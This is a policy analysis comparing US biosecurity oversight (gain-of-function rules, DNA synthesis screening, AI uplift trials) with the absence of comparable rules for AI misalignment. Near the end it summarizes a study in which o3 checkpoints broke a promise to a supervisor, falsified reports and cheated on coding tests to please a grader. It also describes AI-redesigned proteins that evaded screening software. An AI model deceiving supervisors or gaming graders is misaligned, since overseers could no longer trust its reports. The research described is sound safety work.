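Officials who receive a finding need to know what it measures. Most evidence about AI and biological weapons has come from written tests, but a model may answer questions about laboratory work better than most virologists and still be of little use to a beginner doing that work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory.

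The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some biological questions. From June to August 2025, participants worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance. Together the tasks modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, though participants used a harmless one. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

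The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In one task, keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, the difference was significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger share reaching each of 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task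 about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The tasks proved harder than expected, which left the trial too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

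An official could reasonably conclude from the trial that chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, even with the filters off. That counts against the more alarming readings of the written tests. But the trial did not study trained scientists, and the researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also left out obtaining the materials, which is an obstacle for anyone without a laboratory. The models it tested are well out of date by December 2026, so its results can't reassure anyone about current ones.

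For the three central tasks, the pooled model's best estimate was a success rate 1.32 times as high with AI. If that were exactly right, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or two more people in every hundred. No US policy specifies whether that increase is too much, and better data would not settle this harder question. Hong and colleagues observe that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. The answer presumably depends on how many people would try.

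The decision to publish the trial was also private. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the ethical risks and authorized publication, roughly the role the NSABB played for the H5N1 papers. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Critics objected to a similar arrangement in 2012, when NIH managed the NSABB while it judged research NIH had funded. There is no sign that the funders' presence on the board affected this paper, whose results are awkward for both sides of the argument.

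### How the biology rules treat computation

If laboratory work is still the hard part of making a biological weapon, it makes some sense to concentrate the rules there, as US biology policy has mostly done. OSTP left computer experiments out of its 2014 rules, and the 2024 policy only recommended voluntary review of some computer models.

The July 2026 policy has a firmer rule for proposals to create or modify a biological agent that results from in silico research (research by computation alone). The rule applies if creating or modifying the agent would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research. The ban does not cover purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign party that the government has listed as a concern.

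If a university team trains a model to predict how an animal virus might adapt to people and uses it to produce candidate designs, the policy lets an agency fund all of that work. If the team then asks for money to make one of the designs in a laboratory, it faces the same rules as a team that thought of the change without a computer, and probably the same ban. If a listed foreign institution had joined the computer work abroad, the agency could not have funded even that stage. The exception depends on who takes part, regardless of how capable the model is.

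This line is defensible. The Congressional Research Service points out that nobody knows whether an AI-generated design works until someone makes and tests it, and many designs may fail. Researchers also use the same models to develop vaccines and treatments. A broad rule would cover much harmless work.

The line fits poorly with the rest of the policy, because the drafters counted information hazards among the harms that can make research "dangerous". A computer model or a set of designs might be such a hazard, but the funding ban does not cover it. Pannu told Congress that developers were releasing more capable biological models, often without basic safety assessments. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a later check on federally funded laboratories does not cover privately funded users.

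The policy's only provision for AI itself is a group of agency officials, which OSTP will convene to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The U.S. Government text sets no date for the group to meet, names no members and gives it no power to stop or change a project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates the group's role by presenting it as an oversight body that will review the use of the technology. The policy also doesn't say whom a developer should tell after finding that a model could design something dangerous.

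### Screening orders for DNA

Someone with a dangerous biological design usually needs DNA to produce it, and laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies. Those companies can check the order and the customer's identity. This screening is the most concrete of the procedures that officials have tied to AI and biological weapons, because it has a defined trigger, a sequence of steps and a penalty.

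Nucleic acid screening is much older than the concern about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and showed that the technique could be misused. By the middle of the decade, private groups were writing screening software for companies to use voluntarily. The NSABB took up the subject in 2006 and recommended that the government develop guidance for suppliers, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance in 2010. This part of the NSABB's work, at least, gave AI policy something to use.

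Executive Order 14110, on AI, made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. The order directed OSTP to write the rules, according to a federal form for DNA suppliers available on OMB.report. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* gives the release date as April 29, 2024. Under the framework, scientists with this funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it, and suppliers attested to their own compliance. In May 2025, Trump's order on biological research told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

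In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory. DNA manufacturers signed too, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies had something to gain besides safety, since screening puts the burden on another industry. One likely reason the manufacturers signed is that firms that screen orders lose business to competitors that don't.

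#### The policy of November 5, 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its relative RNA.) Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it will work once it is fully in force in October 2027:

1. A scientist with federal life sciences funding orders from a certified supplier.
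2. The supplier verifies the customer.
3. If the order is at least 50 nucleotides long (the units that make up DNA), the supplier runs it through screening software that NIST has verified. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences.
4. If the software flags the order, its operator reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern that it can't resolve.
5. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

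The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified software has approved, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. The penalties match those in the July policy on dangerous research, and both policies implement the same executive order.

Experts mostly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang [王], 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed the rules would make misuse harder, but thought some key terms were vague and the minimum sequence length left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many synthesizers already in use, which manufacturers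 are encouraged but not required to replace. She also noted that scientists can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

As in DURC policy, the largest gap is that the rules bind only people who take federal research money. A private company or individual can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Many suppliers may screen every customer to avoid running two systems, but they don't have to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two pending bills and extend screening to the whole market. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a proposal by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that such rules could spread abroad without a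 treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

NIST is again responsible for making this work, but it has no guaranteed funding. Endy doubted the money would arrive in time.

DNA screening is an indirect channel for AI findings. The Congressional Research Service notes that it puts duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. A company that discovers a dangerous capability in its chatbot has no report to file under this policy. But a researcher who discovers that AI can defeat the screening has an obvious audience. That danger is real because the older screening method compares orders with known threats. CSIS counted 63 organisms and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 when it added those under export control. A newly designed sequence might not resemble any of them closely enough to be flagged.

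### Telling only the people who need to know

Microsoft researchers tested that weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, and found that four screening programs could not reliably detect them. Nobody made the variants, so it is unclear how many would have worked.

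The team followed the procedure that security engineers use for software flaws. This procedure did not come from DURC policy, although it resolved a question that DURC policy had left open. The team privately told the government and the makers of the screening programs about the result, and helped write fixes. Afterwards the programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function. The team published in *Science* only after this, about two years after the project began.

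Thirteen years earlier, the plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because no one could hold the details and decide who should see them. For the Microsoft paper, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, keeps the sensitive data and code, sorted by how hazardous they are. Researchers apply with their name, institution and purpose, experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Microsoft gave the organization money to keep the system running. *Science*, which had published Fouchier's paper in full, accepted the arrangement.

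The comparison slightly favors the new system because its case was easier to handle. The Microsoft data mattered most to a few screening companies, which could fix the problem before publication. In 2012, the details might have mattered to health officials in many countries, and there was no fix to install. The nonprofit also has no legal power to punish someone who leaks, beyond what the signed agreement allows.

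A second proposal would control the data that go into biological AI models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) specifies what each of the five Biosecurity Data Levels would cover.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The great majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
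| 2 | Data on how animal viruses spread or change hosts | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses dangerous | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse | Advance screening and the tightest controls |

At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England and elsewhere.

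There is some evidence that controlling data would help. The developers of two leading biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But when some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 on human viruses, it improved. Withholding data from one model achieves little if anyone can add them back, so the data themselves need guarding. This can't do much about data already in public, so the scheme applies to newly created data. It also assumes that models need specialized data to acquire specialized abilities, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise it if general sequence data turned out to be enough.

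The scheme is designed to avoid the failures of DURC policy. Its rules would also bind privately funded scientists, replace review by funders with review by a neutral board, set deadlines for decisions and provide a right of appeal. Two veterans of the H5N1 dispute, Inglesby and Imperiale, commented on the paper. The paper criticizes DURC policy for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", because this leaves too much to individual judgment. Yet its own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. Under the proposal, a Pathogen Data Board, which Congress would have to create, would turn these definitions into precise rules about particular viruses and amounts of data. Until then, scientists classifying a dataset would face much the same question as those filling in a DURC form in 2014.

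## How well does the template work, in biology and for AI?

NIH quickly applied the first DURC policy. By March 30, 2012, the day after the policy came out, Anthony Fauci had told the Associated Press that the agency had finished searching its projects and found fewer than ten that needed further risk management. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported his count and quoted Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University. Ebright called compulsory review "a tremendous step forward" but saw "a very big weakness" in it, because agencies would report their decisions to their parent departments without an independent check.

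Whether ten is a small number depends on how many projects could have qualified. NIH officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed agents from December 2017 to June 2024 (*High Risk Research*, 2026). Many of these were probably not DURC, since a project also had to involve one of the seven effects and then meet the definition. Agencies send the White House the results of their DURC reviews but don't publish them, so outsiders can't work out what share of the projects raised concern.

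The number of projects referred for review under P3CO, the 2017 review of enhanced pandemic pathogens, is public and small. By July 2025, NIH had referred four to the departmental panel, or about one every two years. Two were bird flu projects that had begun in 2013 and stopped during the funding pause. The panel was willing to accept the experiments in a third project, also on influenza, with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The fourth project received no funding.

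The panel seems to have influenced the few projects it saw. GAO found that NIH had written the panel's recommendations into the terms of the two bird flu awards it examined. But the panel received only four referrals, which could mean either that dangerous proposals are rare, as the NSABB had expected in 2016, or that agencies were failing to spot them.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gives some reason to suspect missed cases. It compared P3CO with five features of effective oversight that GAO had already used to judge nuclear safety and high-containment laboratories. It found clear shortcomings in two of them, transparency and the ability to perform reviews.

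The panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and agencies had to send anything "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. No document explained how likely that had to be. One expert told the auditors that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed that a clearer standard would help. NIH officials thought the wording was adequate, although the NIH institute that made the referrals had written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases.

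The department also kept the panel's membership secret because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. But the secrecy prevented even GAO from judging whether the panel had the right expertise. The department didn't publicly explain how the panel applied its eight criteria either.

In one project that fell outside P3CO review, ordinary grant monitoring picked up a risk that nobody had anticipated from the proposal. The EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, was using NIH money to study bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the work did not qualify for the review because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people, and it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous. In their second-year progress report, the researchers said they had built hybrids of SARS-like viruses. NIH then added a condition that they stop work on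 any hybrid whose growth increased beyond a set amount.

By December 2025 the department had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and to explain the reviews to the public. This was unusual, since federal departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations on pathogen research that GAO made over a decade.

The people who apply the rules at universities had similar trouble with the 2024 policy. Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, scientists and administrators in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024. They supported the policy's aims but found it repetitive and vague, and it came with no money for the extra work. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected universities to interpret the same sentence in different ways. The workshop took place seven months before the policy was due to take effect,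 so later guidance might have cleared up some of the confusion.

### The suspensions of 2025

A review can also fail in ways other than missing cases. After President Trump's May 2025 order, NIH leaders asked staff at its infectious disease institute to identify projects that could count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The staff listed projects, then removed those they judged did not meet the definition. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called the removals inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

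NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. The choice of tuberculosis puzzled many scientists. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, notes that biologists don't usually expect the bacterium to cause a dangerous epidemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Some of the other projects examined the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

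In a July 2025 letter to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations, the American Society for Microbiology objected that NIH had stopped research "long recognized as essential to public health" and had left the country more exposed to disease (ASM, 2025). NIH could reply that it had only paused the work until a policy existed, but a year later it said that 40 of the projects would stay suspended until agencies had issued their guidance.

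In a few weeks, NIH stopped about ten times as many projects as it had referred for P3CO review in more than seven years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts precautionary pauses under a broad new term and the other counts referrals under a narrow one. But NIH's staff and its leaders also produced different lists from the same projects and the same executive order. The staff tried to decide which projects met the definition, while Memoli wanted to include every project that might meet it. When the wording is this loose, the number of projects officials flag depends heavily on how cautious they are.

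### The 2026 policy and its critics

The government defends the July 2026 policy partly as an answer to old complaints about independence. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research, with independent assessments for projects that might make biological agents more harmful. Nextgov quotes the principles from his newspaper article: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and those who fail to report them will be held to account.

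Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has campaigned for stricter rules since the bird flu experiments. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus for being "a lot clearer and more specific" than earlier guidance, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. He was less positive about its replacement, telling Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials might apply it range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Given his support for stricter rules, this criticism is hard to dismiss as a scientist protecting his field's funding. It also fits the text of the policy, which bans research with a "substantial risk" of a harmful outcome without defining that risk.

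Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, told Reardon she thinks the government intended to "put a chill on" any research connected with infectious diseases. There is little public evidence of that intention, but the effect is plausible, because a scientist who drops a borderline project loses that project, while one who goes ahead and misjudges it may lose federal funding for five years. Gronvall adds that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy requires only an expert judgment of likelihood, but it also penalizes scientists who fail to recognize that their work has become DGOF research.

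Others dispute that a ban was needed. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do such research safely. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection control consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap another oversight committee would fill. GAO had already found that the public did not know who reviewed projects under P3CO, and the new review body must publish its members' names and an annual report. The policy does much less about the vague threshold for review, and its drafters left privately funded research for later.

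There is little evidence on what benefits a ban gives up or what harms it prevents. GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 report, and seven said that risky gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Seven also thought it could pose safety and security risks, but GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from this research. The origin of Covid remains in dispute. One of the experts blamed this kind of research "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several possibilities.

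Opinion about particular experiments has changed too. In 2005 the NSABB unanimously supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. According to 虎嗅网, the government would now refuse to fund that kind of work.

### Who pays for the research

An AI policy based on this template would inherit these difficulties. It would also face a new one, because the DURC rules get their force from federal grants, while the companies that build the leading AI models use their own money or their investors'.

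*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) turns the contrast into satire. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, is answering critics who say that virologists can't be trusted to regulate themselves. She points out that her field is subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. That is true of most academic virology, but the rules are much weaker for private laboratories. GAO found in 2023 that of the health department's three programs for risky pathogen research, only the select agent program covered institutions without federal funding, and only if they held a pathogen on its list. Officials had tied P3CO to grants because they believed that federal money paid for most of the relevant research. When GAO asked how much of it was privately funded, the White House could not say.

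A Boston University study that combined two strains of the Covid virus exposed the gap in federal oversight in 2022. University officials said the work fell outside the federal review rules because it was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The select agent rules did not cover the hybrid virus either.

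Congress could close the gap. In a *New York Times* opinion article summarized by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, scientists called the 2024 policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science. They wanted Congress to extend the policy's rules on pandemic pathogens to all such research, whoever funds it. They also wanted the government to regulate AI and other computational tools that could help people design toxins and dangerous microbes. The 2026 policy leaves private research to an interagency working group, which will explore new laws and regulations.

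The policy's definitions are broad enough to include some AI companies, but it exempts most of what they do. The U.S. Government text counts any corporation that conducts life sciences research as a "research institution", and its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Its warning to institutions without federal funding covers government contracts as well as grants, so an AI company that ran its own virus laboratory and hoped to sell to the government would have some reason to comply. However, the main prohibition applies to research with a biological agent, and purely computational work is exempt.

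Biology already has some rules that do not depend on grants. Congress created the select agent rules by law, so private laboratories that hold a listed pathogen also face inspections and background checks. A similar AI law might require developers to register models with certain capabilities. It would resemble the select agent program more than DURC policy, and someone would still have to decide which capabilities require registration.

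### Experiments with a plan, and models without one

A DURC review starts with a proposal in which the scientist names the agent, describes the experiment and says what might result. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can describe the data and computing power for a training run, but may learn only afterwards that the model can troubleshoot a virology experiment. A committee that met before training would therefore have little to review.

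The contrast with biology is smaller than it looks. In criticizing the 2026 policy, Gronvall argues that biologists can't foresee their results either, and NIH learned about EcoHealth's hybrid viruses only from a progress report. The rules for biology have adapted by adding later checks. For example, the 2026 policy requires scientists to keep evaluating their work, and to stop and report it within 24 hours if it may have become DGOF research. An AI developer could similarly test a model after training, hold back its release if it shows a dangerous ability, and report the result to a named office.

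Such a rule would also have to require developers to look for dangerous abilities. If they only had to report the ones they found, the safest course for a company would be to test as little as possible. To prevent this, the biological policy punishes a failure to recognize DGOF research as well as a failure to report it. That is fair only if scientists know what to look for, so an AI version would have to specify the tests.

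Review before training makes more sense for software with a narrow biological purpose, as Hanke and colleagues propose. In October 2022, before chatbots became a public concern, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the NSABB was considering the risk from computer programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

### Releases that nobody can take back

The H5N1 dispute was about publication, and AI companies face a similar decision when they consider releasing a model's weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them. In 2012, Osterholm made the same point about the flu papers.

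Someone who reads a paper on airborne flu still needs the skill to follow it, whereas a capable model, once downloaded, can also explain the steps, answer questions and suggest what to try when an experiment fails. The model may therefore add more to a beginner's abilities than the paper does, although the laboratory trials have struggled to measure how much more.

A company that keeps a model's weights and offers access over the internet has more control than any journal. It can refuse requests, change its safeguards overnight or block customers, as Anthropic did in September 2026 with scientists whose work it considered dangerous. The NSABB never had these options, so a policy modeled closely on its work would focus on release and neglect most of what a company can do afterwards.

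For weights that anyone can download, the obvious remedy is to act before release. The 2026 policy includes a modest example from publishing. It suggests that journals consider reviewing papers on potential DGOF research more strictly than usual, and says that authors should describe their precautions in a cover letter if a journal asks. A risk mitigation plan can also include telling the publisher before submission. Websites that distribute AI models could adopt similar steps, but these would be voluntary, and a developer who disliked one site's rules could use another.

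The alternative is to assume that the knowledge will spread and to guard the materials. In their June 2026 letter on DNA orders, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. If they are right, the remaining barriers, including the screening of DNA orders, matter more. Suppliers are responsible for screening, so it works the same way whether a customer's design came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. The present rules leave out private buyers, but Congress could fix that without regulating AI. The approach is much less useful for other kinds of misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack with a model's help, for example, doesn't have to order anything from a supplier.

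### Lists and outcomes

The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 started from a list of 15 agents. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent starting point, because it can be used to generate text about any pathogen, including ones nobody has thought to list.

Lists had already caused trouble in biology. The virus that causes Covid was new when the pandemic began, so it was on no list. The CDC could have made it a select agent, but laboratories would then have had to report every patient sample in which they found it, and only registered laboratories could have done much of the work on treatments. The law lets officials waive such requirements in an emergency, but for at most 60 days. The CDC therefore left the virus off. In November 2021 it listed only certain hybrids of the virus with the older SARS virus, after an institution voluntarily told officials that it planned to do such research.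 Boston University's hybrid was not covered because it combined two strains of the newer virus.

The 2026 policy replaces lists with outcomes, and in this respect it suits AI better than its predecessors did. Evaluators can ask whether a model would help someone make a pathogen more transmissible without first naming the pathogen. Pannu and colleagues had recommended this approach.

But two people will usually agree on what is on a list. P3CO had no list, and GAO found that officials disagreed about whether "reasonably anticipated" was clear enough. The 2026 policy has none either, and Lipsitch thinks it could turn out far too loose or far too strict. An AI policy that copied the outcomes would have the same uncertainty. Its drafters would have to say how much help from a model is too much, and compared with what. They might do this with numerical thresholds or worked examples, which the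 participants in Reno also wanted for the biological rules. Neither would remove all doubt, but NIH's experience in 2025 suggests what can happen without them.

### Who would run it

The five features GAO used to judge P3CO can also provide a rough check on federal AI testing. The table compares the 2023 audit with what is publicly known about CAISI, the government's AI testing center. GAO has not made this comparison.

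| Feature | P3CO, as GAO found it in 2023 | Testing by CAISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to perform reviews | The panel saw only what funding agencies referred | Officials test models under voluntary agreements |
| Transparency | Secret membership; little information on how the panel applied its criteria | Terms of the 2026 agreements undisclosed; testing framework still unpublished in September |
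| Technical expertise | GAO could not tell | Specialists from several agencies take part |
| Independence | Separate committees decided what to refer | Officials do not work for the developers |
| Enforcement | The funding agency could set conditions or refuse money | No federal law makes companies report their safety results |

The two arrangements share the weaknesses in the first two rows. In each, officials depend on someone else to bring them the case, and outsiders can't see how they judge it. The arrangements differ most in enforcement. NIH could decline to fund an experiment, whereas CAISI has no grant to withhold. The government can still use powers outside the testing agreements, as it did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to an Anthropic model.

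A lack of expertise may be the weak point in practice for both biology and AI, because the White House's biosecurity staff has shrunk since President Biden left office. White House staff were supposed to write the guidance on computational research that would have extended DURC policy to AI, and OSTP must now convene the group that monitors AI in the life sciences. CAISI can test models without these staff. But if a test produced an alarming result, health, security and law enforcement agencies would have to decide together what to do, and the White House normally convenes them.

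Staff losses may also help explain why the July 2026 policy and the DNA screening policy both came out late. But no official has given staff losses as the reason, and disagreements between agencies could have caused similar delays.

The 2026 policy increases the demand for experts. Its review body needs people who know molecular biology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and several other fields, and have no conflicts of interest. Universities also need their own qualified committees. The policy requires the review body's membership to be published, which addresses GAO's complaint about secrecy but may make recruitment harder. Officials had kept the P3CO panel's names private after colleagues received threats.

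## Why did misalignment findings have no comparable template?

When a company finds that its AI model can help people make biological weapons, it can describe the problem in words officials already use, and several federal departments employ specialists who would understand it. There is less shared vocabulary and expertise for a model that misbehaves without any malicious user. Two studies from 2026, one on each kind of problem, illustrate the difference.

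### Novices with chatbots

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chatbots help beginners with computer-based biology problems that matter for biosecurity. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants used either several leading models or the ordinary internet alone to work on eight sets of tasks, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

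The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds, because ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the two conditions, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Hong and colleagues, who put novices in a real laboratory, found no significant difference on the central tasks. An official who read both studies might struggle to say how dangerous the models were, but both studies measured uplift.

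### A model that learned to please its grader

The second study concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader scores the attempts. Training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores, so a model may learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what its developers wanted. Researchers call this tendency "reward-seeking". It is hard to detect because developers try to make the grader reward what they want, and when they succeed, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-aligned one.

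*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for deception, trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behavior and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. None of the documents described AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

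The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is how often a copy shows behavior $f$. In the first term, the grader ($G$) prefers $f$ and the developer ($D$) prefers its opposite; in the second, their preferences are reversed. A large positive gap means the model's behavior follows the grader's preference, while a gap near zero means the swap made little difference.

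The researchers began with choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. They tested four versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at successive points in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They set the grader against the model's users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. They converted the rates to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a habit that a model already shows 95% of the time has little room to grow. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor widened during training. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

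A further test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

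The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not teach it to lie. The other copy changed much more, and mostly stopped lying after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it had learned about grading.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please one known party. It usually identified the right party, though it did poorly with the model trained to please users. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

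The study's evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run, and its tasks were mostly short. It tested unfinished versions of o3, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The method also took many attempts to get working, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the invented documents hadn't had their intended effect.

### Five questions about each finding

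The table puts both findings through the five parts of a policy template.

| Question | Biological uplift | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| What do officials call it? | "Uplift", or a dual-use capability | No settled term; "loss of control" describes a possible consequence |
| What test counts? | People with the model compared with people without it; no official threshold | None that officials are known to have adopted |
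| Who receives it? | CAISI, with help from weapons and health specialists, if the developer shares it | CAISI, if the developer shares it; no specialist department |
| Who decides what to do? | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer |
| What can officials order? | Little about the model, but they can refuse grants for laboratory work and require screened DNA | Nothing specific to the finding |

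The question of who decides has the same answer for both findings, and enforcement differs less than one might expect. As the Congressional Research Service points out, Congress has given no agency broad authority over AI, which affects both equally. Biology has the advantage in vocabulary, measurement and specialist staff. Officials can also intervene at physical steps outside the model, for example by screening DNA orders, but they have no equivalent order to screen when a model deceives its supervisor.

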